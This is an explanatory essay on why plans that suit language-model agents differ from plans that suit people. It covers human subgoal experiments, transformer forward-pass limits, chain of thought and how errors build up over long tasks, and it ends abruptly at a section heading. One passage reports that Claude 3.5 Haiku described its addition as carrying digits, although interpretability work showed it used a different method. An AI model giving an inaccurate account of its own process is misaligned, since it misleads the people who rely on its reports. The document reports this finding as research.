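# Why the Plans That Suit AI Systems Differ from the Plans That Suit People, and What This Means for Dividing Up Tasks

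## What a plan is, and why people divide tasks the way they do

A plan is an ordered set of steps meant to bring about a stated goal. Every plan has a *planner*, the person or system that writes it, and an *executor*, the person, language model or ordinary computer program that carries it out. The two are often the same, as when a cook makes a shopping list and then goes to the shop, but a manager may also write a procedure for a clerk, and an engineer may write one for an AI system. A plan that works well for one executor can work badly for another. For example, a cook can follow the recipe instruction "season to taste", but a kitchen robot can't.

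A *step* is a part of a plan that has its own sub-goal and that the executor can carry out, and somebody can check, as a unit. *EMERGE-Policy* (2026) describes a robot control system that writes every step as three entries: the object, the change to make to it, and the condition that shows the step is complete. For putting a cup away, these might be the cup, its move from the table to the shelf, and a camera image of the cup on the shelf. The system keeps the list of steps in a text file and marks each one when it succeeds. When a check fails, the system writes a diagnosis, adds a small recovery step, and returns to the original plan once that step has worked.

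*Task decomposition* means dividing a task into smaller tasks, doing them separately and combining the results. There is nearly always more than one way to divide a task. An accountant can divide a company's annual accounts by department, by month or by type of expense, and each choice leads to different steps and different handovers between them.

### The loop of a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes one *forward pass*, a single run of the network. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one forward pass, which is partly why current models usually write a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning in text, before they answer or act.

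On its own, a model produces only text. To make a *language-model agent*, engineers run the model in a loop with outside software. Suppose the task is to add up a folder of invoices. The model receives instructions that state the task and list the available tools. It writes a short chain of thought, for instance that it needs to know what the folder contains. Then it writes a *tool call*, which is a request for outside software to do something, in this case to list the files. The software lists them and adds the result to the text. The model processes this longer text, then writes more reasoning and another tool call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

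The software around the model is the *harness*. It supplies the instructions, the tools and the memory, and it runs the loop. The model's only input is the text in its *context window*, which includes the instructions and the record of the work so far. If a long job fills the window, the harness has to shorten the record, or the agent has to keep notes in a file and reload them when it needs them.

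### Counting the cost of a plan

Some simple bookkeeping shows why two executors may need different plans. It is an explanatory device introduced here, and no study cited below uses it in this form:

**cost of a plan to an executor = the sum of its step costs + the cost of passing results between steps + the expected cost of redoing failed work**

The unit can be minutes, money or effort. The last term is the sum, over all the steps, of the chance that a step fails multiplied by the time, money or effort needed to fix the failure. All of these amounts vary from one executor to another, so the plan with the lowest total varies too.

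An office worker who does not know how to program might have to enter 400 invoice records into a database. (The numbers here are invented.) Entering each record by hand takes 30 seconds, so all 400 take 200 minutes. Writing a script, a small program that enters all the records automatically, would take the worker 240 minutes, most of it spent learning how. A language-model agent could also use either plan, clicking through the form at 10 seconds a record or writing the script in 3 minutes.

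| Executor | Enter records one by one | Write a script | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 200 minutes | 240 minutes | One by one |
| Agent | 67 minutes | 3 minutes | Script |

The agent is three times as fast as the office worker by hand and eighty times as fast with a script, and this difference changes which plan is faster. A script saves time above 480 records for the office worker and above 18 for the agent. Both should work by hand with 10 records and use a script with 1,000, so they need different plans only between 18 and 480. A professional programmer who could write the script in a quarter of an hour should also use one at 400 records, so the best plan in this example depends on how long each step takes and has little to do with whether the executor is human.

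The table leaves out failures. Suppose the agent's script has a one-in-four chance of a fault, and a faulty script sends out 400 wrong payments, which take 300 minutes to reverse. This adds an expected 75 minutes and brings the script plan to 78, so clicking through the form becomes the better plan for the agent too, as long as mistakes made that way are rare and easy to correct. If the script only fills in a draft that the agent can delete and produce again, the expected extra time is under a minute. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, makes the same distinction between digital and physical work. Trying again on a computer usually takes little time or effort, but once a robot has changed something in the world, the plan has to account for whether anyone can undo the change.

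Passing results between steps takes no extra work in this example because a single executor does everything. It would take work if the office worker gave half of the invoices to a colleague, because somebody would have to explain the form to the colleague and merge the colleague's entries with the rest.

### Where people divide a task

The bookkeeping starts from a finished plan and leaves out the effort of thinking one up. For people this effort is large, and most psychological research on planning deals with it. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and starts by counting the possible plans. Somebody who faces *N* decisions in a row, with *K* options at each, has *K* to the power *N* possible sequences to choose from. Four options and ten decisions give 1,048,576 sequences. If the person can find a good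 halfway point, the problem splits into two parts of five decisions each, which leaves only 2 × 1,024, or 2,048, sequences to consider.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose a rule for how people find one. They give the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office, a trip this person rarely makes. Going first to a familiar café may lengthen the walk a little, but it makes the route much easier to work out. Their theory treats an environment as a network of places with connections between them. Each stage of a trip, from a place *s* to a subgoal *z*, receives a score:

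**score(s, z) = the average of (− length of the path − time spent searching for it)**

A unit of search time counts as much as a step of the path. The value of a trip is the sum of the scores of its stages, and the value of a set of subgoals is the average value of all the trips a person might have to make in that environment. The best way to divide the task is to use the set of subgoals with the highest value.

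Search time depends on how the planner searches, so the best way to divide a task does too. Correa and colleagues show this on a small grid with a start, a goal and an optional subgoal halfway between them. *Breadth-first search* examines every place one move away, then every place two moves away, and so on. *Iterative deepening* tries all short paths, then starts again with a higher limit on length. It repeats work, but it needs to remember only the path it is currently trying. Both methods found the goal with less search when they had the halfway point as a subgoal. A third method, which moves at random, took longer with the subgoal because random movement often reaches the goal without passing through the middle. The simulation involved no people or AI systems, but it shows that the same division of the same task can help one search method and slow another.

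To test the theory on people, Correa and colleagues built 30 networks of eight places each. Each online participant made 30 longer trips in one of these networks, with short trips in between. Participants saw only the connections of the place where they currently stood, and the places' icons were arranged randomly on a circle so that distance on the screen gave no clue to distance in the network. Afterwards, the researchers asked them, for ten trips, which place they would visit along the way and which they would set as a subgoal. Finally, they asked which place participants would choose for instant teleportation. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers analyzed only the 806 who had navigated efficiently enough.

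The researchers compared several theories by how much better each predicted the answers than random guessing did. On the direct question about subgoals, their own theory, combined with iterative deepening, reached a test statistic of 5,183 (higher means a better fit). Two rival theories, which derive subgoals from the structure of the environment or of its solutions and do not count search time, reached 3,930 and 3,679. A simple rule of thumb called *betweenness centrality*, which favours places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, did better than all of them, at 5,598. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like this rule because it takes less computation than the full calculation. That is plausible, since the rule and the theory mostly pick the same places, but the data would look much the same if people followed the rule for some other reason.

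The answers also agreed, though only modestly, with what participants had done earlier. Where there were several shortest routes, people had taken one consistent with the subgoal they later chose in 75.4% of cases, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions had also told participants that subgoals might help. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about where people divide a task than about whether they would divide it unprompted.

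The theory that scored 3,930 comes from *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014). It holds that the best set of subtasks is the one that makes the solutions to a whole collection of tasks quickest to find, given that tasks can share subtasks. The paper also shows that a bad division can be worse than none. In a simulation of four connected rooms, a learning program with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned to reach a goal faster than a program without routines. A program with routines for reaching the corners learned more slowly than either.

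Solway and colleagues then looked for the same preference in people. Forty participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations from drills on which locations were neighbours, without seeing a map. Every location had three neighbours, so none stood out by its number of connections. The participants then chose a site for a bus stop that would save them steps on later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, they made the two locations that joined the halves of the town their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. In a second experiment, ten people marked the locations on the shortest route between two points in any order, and tended to mark the connecting location first, as though they had worked out the crossing before the details on either side.

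A further experiment replaced navigation with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle has natural regions, each corresponding to a position of the largest disk. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Seventeen participants mostly took the solution with one boundary, and seven mostly took the one with two. These groups are small, but the finding that people divide a task at its narrow passages agrees with the much larger experiment nine years later.

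### What people leave out

People also save effort by planning in a simplified version of the problem. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, compare this to a map, which is useful because it omits most of the country. They use the term *construal* for the set of details that a person takes into account, and they define its value as

**value(c) = U(c) − |c|**

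where U(c) is how well the person does in the real task with a plan made from construal *c*, and |c| is the number of details in it. In their experiments the task was to steer a dot through a maze, and the details were the obstacles. Each move cost one point and each obstacle considered cost one point. Taken by itself, then, an obstacle deserves attention only if overlooking it would cost more than one extra move.

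In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model sorted the 84 obstacles into those worth considering and those not, and this split predicted which ones people reported noticing. A stricter version tested memory directly by showing 78 people two obstacles and asking which one had been in the maze. Some of these mazes contained obstacles that were far from the best route but still determined it, and the model again predicted people's answers.

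Ho and colleagues tested whether people simply remember what they looked at or passed close to. They showed the same patterns to 88 new people who had no route to plan, and had another 80 follow a trail of markers along a path an earlier participant had taken. The model still helped predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for these groups' answers. It also remained a significant predictor alongside ten alternative explanations, including distance from the route and several kinds of ordinary search.

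The study does not explain how anyone finds a good construal without first examining every detail, which would defeat the purpose of simplifying. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) offers one answer. Its model starts to simulate what will happen, looks only where the simulation is heading, and adds an object to its picture of the scene when the simulation is about to involve it. The model includes only a small share of the objects and still makes useful predictions.

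### The shape of human plans

Search takes *working memory* as well as time. Working memory holds information while a person is using it, and people have little of it. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts its central capacity at three to five meaningful items in young adults. An older and better-known estimate, by the psychologist George Miller, was about seven. The two estimates differ partly in what they count as an item. In an example from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, the twelve digits 911 007 101 123 make four items, or *chunks*, for a person who recognises each group of three. The same paper reviews evidence that the limit also changes with the material, from around eight for digits to between one and two for pictures of shaded cubes. Familiarity matters more here than the exact figure, because a chunk can be large only if the person has already learned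 it.

One consequence is that people plan few steps ahead. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) found that participants in a three-step task thought ahead for part of the way and relied on habit for the rest, and that they thought less far ahead under time pressure. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, participants traced a path through a branching pattern of disks that scrolled down a screen. Each point had two branches, so looking one step further ahead doubled the number of paths to compare. Participants who looked further ahead revised their plan less often, as one would expect if they could do only a fixed amount of calculation per step. People look further ahead with practice. Kuperwajs and colleagues report robust evidence that expert players of a board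 game, a larger relative of noughts and crosses, look more moves ahead than novices do. They also list it as an open question how a person with limited memory ought to search, since most theories, including that of Correa and colleagues, penalize only search time. It is thus reasonable to infer that small working memories lead to short plans, but researchers have yet to work out the details.

Human plans also rely on familiar subgoals. In *Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015), people planned three to five moves among six locations, where most moves won or lost a little, three lost 70 points and one won 140. Different people came to favour different short sequences of moves for reaching the same subgoals. *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015), a commentary on this experiment, compares the habit to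 travel on the London Underground, where passengers build new journeys around a stretch they already know from their commute. It also describes a drawback of the habit. On one five-move problem, most people chose a sequence worth 60 points when the best was worth 70. The best sequence included a heavy loss early on, and people tended not to explore what came after such a loss. They still found the second-best of all the possible sequences, with a fraction of the effort of checking every one.

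A subgoal can even lie off the direct route. *A space of goals*, a paper on the information an agent needs to reach its goals, discusses a mountaineering technique called "aiming off". A walker looking for a bridge in fog aims well to the left of it, then turns right on reaching the river. If the walker headed straight for the bridge and reached the river without seeing it, they would not know which way to turn. The detour makes the path longer, and a walker with a satellite receiver would not need it, but each part is easy to follow and ends at something unmistakable.

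Reaching the river also shows the walker that the first part is complete. Such signs are useful because working memory holds only a few items, and a person can stop holding a step in mind once it is clearly finished. There is little direct evidence, though, that people shape their plans to make progress visible. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* comes closest, describing an experiment in which participants collected points towards two goals. In the easy version, they concentrated on one goal when it would have been better to advance both in 29% of the trials where the two strategies conflicted, and they almost never made the opposite mistake. In a harder version, the figures were 28% and 6%. Participants evidently liked to complete one thing before turning to the next, but the experiment did not test whether they did so to see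 progress, to spare their memory or to avoid planning for two goals at once.

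## What a language model can do within a single step

People keep their steps small largely because working memory holds only a few items. A language model can compare thousands of words at the same time, but it can carry out only a fixed number of operations in a row before it has to write something down. It can therefore do some work in one step that would take a person all morning, but may need several steps for something a person finds easy.

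### Inside a forward pass

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks made of a stack of similar layers. The text enters the stack as a row of positions, one for each token. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* brings information to every position from the positions before it, and a second component then processes the information at each position. A layer handles all the positions at once, but the layers run one after another. The number of layers, called the model's *depth*, stays the same however long the text is.

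Within a single step, a language model works much like an office where thousands of clerks sit in a row, each holding one word. In every round, each clerk reads the notes of the clerks to the left and writes a new note. After a fixed number of rounds, the last clerk announces the next word. A longer text requires more clerks, but the number of rounds stays the same.

After the model produces a token, it adds the token to its input and runs through its layers again, which is how a chain of thought adds depth. A result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token, so a model that writes 500 tokens before its answer performs 500 passes in sequence, and each can build on the ones before it.

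### Forty swaps and forty lists

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and the task is to find their final arrangement after a list of 40 swaps, such as "positions 1 and 3". A person with five real cups can make the swaps one at a time, almost without thinking. A model that has to answer immediately must work out the effect of all 40 in one pass. The order of the swaps matters, so the model can't just count how often each position appears in the list. For example, starting from ABC, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCA, but reversing the order of the swaps gives CAB.

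Writing out the intermediate states divides the task into small steps. The model starts from ABCDE. If the first swap exchanges positions 1 and 3, it writes CBADE. If the next exchanges positions 3 and 5, it writes CBEDA. Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so each pass requires little computation, and the model completes the task in 40 short lines.

Suppose somebody has 40 lists of 50 names each and wants to know which list contains a particular name. A person who reads three names a second needs about eleven minutes to read them all. In a transformer, attention can compare the name in the question with all 2,000 names at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, call this kind of exact lookup trivial when the items come from a finite set, because each item can have its own code and the comparison scores highest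 where two codes match. Names often take up several tokens, so a real model may need a few layers, but it does not need more layers for more lists. Going through the lists one by one makes sense for a person but helps the model little, as long as all the lists fit into its context window.

### What the theory establishes

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before its answer, relative to the length of the input, *n*.

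| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to the logarithm of *n* (about 10 for an input of 1,000) | Slightly more at best |
| In proportion to *n* | Also every problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states |
| In proportion to a power of *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

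The cups have 120 possible orders, and each swap turns one order into another, so a model can track them with a number of tokens proportional to *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens would help, so a very short chain of thought adds little on long inputs of this kind.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that a transformer that writes *T* intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with *T* logic gates can. One of their examples is the cup task in mathematical form, which combines rearrangements of five objects. They also trained transformers on this task and three others. Without a chain of thought, the models could add remainders, which is easy to do in parallel, but on the three serial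 tasks they needed a great many layers or failed. With a chain of thought, a few layers were enough.

These theorems have limits that matter for real models. The claim that no transformer of fixed depth can follow the cups rests partly on a conjecture about circuits that most theorists accept but nobody has proved. The claim also concerns lists of swaps that grow without end, so it does not rule out following a list of any particular length. Combining forty swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, gives the answer in six rounds. A model with several dozen layers should have room for that. A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable network settings exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use a simplified form of attention and a small change to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal add that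 running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably take too much computation in practice.

The overall picture has held up since. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results on transformers without a chain of thought place them within the same class of shallow circuits, but that a transformer with an unlimited chain can imitate any computer program.

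### How much trained models do in one pass

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the limit in small transformers that they trained from scratch. Their main task closely resembles the cups example. Each item in a sequence is a rearrangement of five objects, one of the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model has to give their combined effect. To make learning easier, the researchers supplied the correct running result at every position during training. A model with two layers could then track about 8 rearrangements in a single pass, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

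Models that wrote down the running result after every rearrangement answered correctly at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced these results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 answers. Extra tokens therefore help on such a task only if they carry intermediate results.

He and colleagues also varied the size of the written steps. Models that skipped some of the intermediate results, and so had to combine several rearrangements at each step, did no better than chance. They probably failed because training did not teach them to take larger steps, rather than because they had too few layers, since a four-layer model can track about 30 rearrangements in one pass. If so, the largest step a model can manage depends on the steps it was trained on as well as its number of layers.

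Results from larger, general-purpose models support the same conclusion. He et al. put the puzzle into words for Qwen3, a family of openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed the effect of each rotation and asked for the final orientation. With its full chain of thought, the largest model answered 62% of the questions correctly after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain, no model got more than 3% right, even after four rotations. The models did equally badly on two versions of the puzzle that a shallow network can solve in theory, so something other than the limited depth of a forward pass must have held them back, perhaps the strangeness of the puzzle.

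Tests on ordinary mathematics better show how hard a problem such models can solve without writing anything. The researchers let four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reason as usual, replaced the reasoning with filler and then forced an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models still solved between 13% and 33%, with the largest model solving the most. On the 2024 AIME, a harder contest for American high-school students, the largest model's score fell by 82 percentage points, and it solved nothing when its reasoning was left empty. Larger models solved more of the MATH-500 problems in one pass, but the share they could solve only with written reasoning stayed about the same, at 52% to 60%.

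These figures probably understate what a model can do in a single pass. The researchers took the reasoning away from models that had learned to rely on it, and a model trained to answer immediately might do better. The strongest models of 2026 are also likely to do better than these four.

In another part of the experiment, shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, whereas shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as deleting all the reasoning. Once a sentence states the answer, the model in its last pass only has to find it, a lookup like the search for a name. If the tokens are shuffled, the model has to put them back in order first.

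Checking can also be a lookup. A second model can check 40 lines of cup positions in parallel by comparing each line with the previous line and the swap between them. If the text gives only the final order, the checker has to redo the whole task. A step small enough to write down is therefore easier to check, although a model can use such written results even when people cannot read them.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

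A large model is deep enough to do a few operations in a row within one pass and wide enough to do many side by side. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found examples of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activates an internal representation of Texas, which then leads to Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model activated "rabbit" as a possible last word before it began the second line. Some planning can therefore happen within a pass without appearing in the text.

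To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. In the schoolbook method, a person adds the ones first, then the tens with the carried 1. This order suits people because they have to keep only one small sum and one carried digit in mind at a time.

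The researchers then asked the model how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to calculate by one process and to explain calculations by imitating the explanations in its training text. An engineer who designs a plan for a model by asking it to list its steps may therefore receive a description of how people do the task.

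These findings come from an indirect method. The researchers replaced parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, then traced how these components influence one another. The replacement is imperfect and takes the model's attention patterns as given. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

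Tests on the original model support the account of addition. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active when the model predicts the year in a journal citation by adding volume 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account implies. *A geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, also describes addition as several small problems solved in parallel. To add 6 and 8, the model studied there separately works out the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, which together identify the answer. The details differ from those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so models may not all add in the same way, but neither method resembles column addition.

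### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task

Two tasks can require the same operations, yet a model may do better on one because it is more common in the text the model learned from. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression*. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next word of Internet text, so they should do better on common tasks and on tasks whose correct answer is a likely piece of text. The researchers tested this on eleven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

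| Task | Familiar case | Unfamiliar case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% correct when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely string of words |
| Reverse the order of some words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is unlikely |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% in the most common version | 23% in a rare version |

Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the Internet. A person with pencil and paper would need about the same time for both calculations.

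These results are old, but the effect persisted after GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers. It did much better on the rare versions of tasks, often as well as on the common ones. But its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging on the cipher task from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The researchers also made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, and the model then did better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

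A model can also need more tokens for an unfamiliar task, even when its accuracy barely changes. When o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right every time. When it used the second letters, it was right 99.9% of the time but wrote far more tokens. In three of the five pairs of tasks, however, the number of tokens was almost the same.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still presents sensitivity to probability as a general trait of these systems. However, the figures for o1-preview are two years old and do not show how large the effect is in current models. McCoy and colleagues suggest one remedy, running code, which agents can already do. A few lines of Python decode a cipher equally well whether the message is likely or not. An agent that can run code can therefore replace an unfamiliar step, decoding by an unusual rule, with a familiar one,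 writing a short program.

People also find familiar material easier. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that people and models both reason better about situations that fit their expectations than about abstract or implausible ones. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to respond. But different things are familiar to people and to models. Someone who has never used a cipher will find a rare one no harder than a common one, while a model may have been trained on thousands of examples of the common one.

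### Whether people and models find the same items hard

If models failed mainly on items that people find hard, a person could judge how large a step is for a model by how hard the step feels to them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether they do, using 32 models from 2020 to 2023. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. For each item, the researchers estimated the percentage of people who would fail, based for example on the number of letters in an anagram or the number of digits carried in an addition.

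The models made more errors as the estimated difficulty rose, so human judgement was a useful guide on average. But it could not show where the models were safe to rely on, because even among the easiest items there was almost no range in which they could be trusted completely. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more yet failed at "Add 3913 and 92", which a person who had seen the long addition would not think to check. The models sometimes succeeded when the same question was written as a sum.

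Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found a different pattern with newer models and exam questions. They gave 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, more than 4,000 questions whose difficulty for students was known from field tests. For each exam, they counted the questions in the hardest third for students that over 90% of the models answered correctly, and the questions in the easiest third that fewer than half of the models answered correctly.

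| Test | Hard for students, easy for models | Easy for students, hard for models | Correlation of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 22.1% | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 25.5% | 0.0% | 0.30 |
| SAT mathematics | 32.2% | 1.3% | 0.39 |

The last column shows how closely the order of difficulty for students matches the order for models, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlations are low, partly because the models found so many questions easy. On the medical test, over 90% of them answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, which leaves few differences to compare. Almost all the mismatches are questions that students found hard and models found easy. Medical questions are hard for students because there is so much to remember, and a model has learned far more facts than any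 student. Few examination questions resemble 40 swaps of cups or a rare cipher, so these tests provide little evidence about how hard models find such tasks.

Other studies find more agreement between people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* reports that Llama-2-70b was less confident on sentences about reciprocal actions, on which people also make more errors. Two newer reasoning models made no mistakes on the same material, so a shared difficulty may disappear as models improve.

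The type of work matters as well. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines many studies in which models marked pupils' short answers. Agreement among human markers on a question did not reliably predict how closely a model's marks matched theirs. People disagree when a question or its marking scheme is vague, while models have trouble with things such as children's spelling, which differs from most of their training text and breaks into unusual tokens.

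When a planner hands a task to someone else, it has to estimate how difficult the task will be for them, and models are not very good at this. Li, Chen and colleagues also showed each model the questions with their correct answers and asked how difficult they were. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty students actually had. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44, while GPT-5, which answered more questions correctly, reached only 0.34. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. For most models, the difficulty ratings predicted the model's own mistakes only slightly better than chance. This is an indirect test of self-knowledge, because the models rated the questions with the answers in front of them, but it suggests that a model's general impression of difficulty is a weak basis for deciding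 how finely to divide a task, whether a person or the model itself will carry it out.

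## How errors build up over many steps, and how small the steps should be

How finely to divide a task depends on how often a step goes wrong and on what happens afterwards. Suppose a plan has *n* steps and the executor does each one correctly with probability *p*. Suppose also that an error in one step does not change the chance of an error in another, and that nobody repairs anything. The plan succeeds only if every step does, and the probabilities of independent events multiply:

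**chance that all n steps succeed = p × p × … × p = pⁿ**

An executor that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 10 steps without error in 90% of attempts and 100 steps in 37%. It completes 1,000 steps without error about once in 23,000 attempts.

Solving the formula for *n* shows that a plan of ln *s* / ln *p* steps succeeds with probability *s*. A plan with an even chance of success can have about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 690 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point allows plans ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

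Real executors break both assumptions. Agents notice and correct some of their mistakes. If an agent errs in 1% of steps but fixes nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the agent completes 100 steps correctly in 90% of attempts, compared with 37% without corrections.

Errors can also have a common cause. Suppose an agent misreads the date format in one run out of 100 and gets every date in that run wrong, but makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of dates right, but it now gets through 100 dates without error in 99% of runs. Retrying may not help in the bad run, though, because the agent may misread the format the same way each time.

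### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out a long plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If *apple* is 12 and *chair* is −5, the model should answer 12 and then 7. Because the researchers supplied the dictionary and chose the words, the model didn't have to plan or know anything beyond simple addition.

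They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 words without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per word, it would have done so in 86% of them.

The models became less accurate as a run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes carried forward in the total can't explain the decline. They considered two other possible causes, the growing length of the text and the errors in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

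Both the length of the history and the errors in it reduced accuracy. Even after a history with no errors, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start. The more errors the researchers put into the history, the worse the models did, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse when it contained errors. One possible reason is that models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a long list of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

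The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that this training may reward models for getting the answer right rather than for continuing the text. The setup also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh, which may help too. Models without such training did better when the researchers removed the earlier turns from their context. Asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

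Written reasoning also lets a model do more in one turn. Without it, even the largest models failed to add more than about six numbers at once, which is consistent with the limits of a single forward pass. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. Sinha and colleagues remark that people usually get better at a task with practice, while these models got worse, but they did not test people.

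### Errors that later steps inherit

These results come from 2025 models, and the evidence about newer ones is less direct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) follows up the work with Qwen3 models of the same sizes. Adding blocks of text to the context harmed the models' ability to keep a counter up to date far more than their ability to process the current item. Keeping track of where a task stands can therefore be harder for a model than carrying out each step.

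Stronger models also have trouble with this. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests models on long sequences of data analysis and sorts their wrong answers by cause. Problems specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. In the largest group of these, the model did the current work correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. An analyst makes the same kind of error by removing the wrong customers from a table in the morning and correctly averaging the rest in the afternoon. Failures to recall earlier information were less common.

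Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to get the next step wrong. An inherited error spoils the result even if the model gets the next step right, so better reasoning about that step can't prevent the bad result. The 2026 results are much better evidence for inherited errors than for self-conditioning, which may be rare in models that reason before each answer.

To repair an inherited error, an agent has to find where it began. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models could do this from the record of a failed run. On software engineering tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B named the exact step in only 17.9% and 19.1% of cases, and models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 struggled too. The models found it far easier to judge whether a run had failed at all. This is a reason to check the work after each step, when a new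 error can only have come from that step.

### A million moves, one at a time

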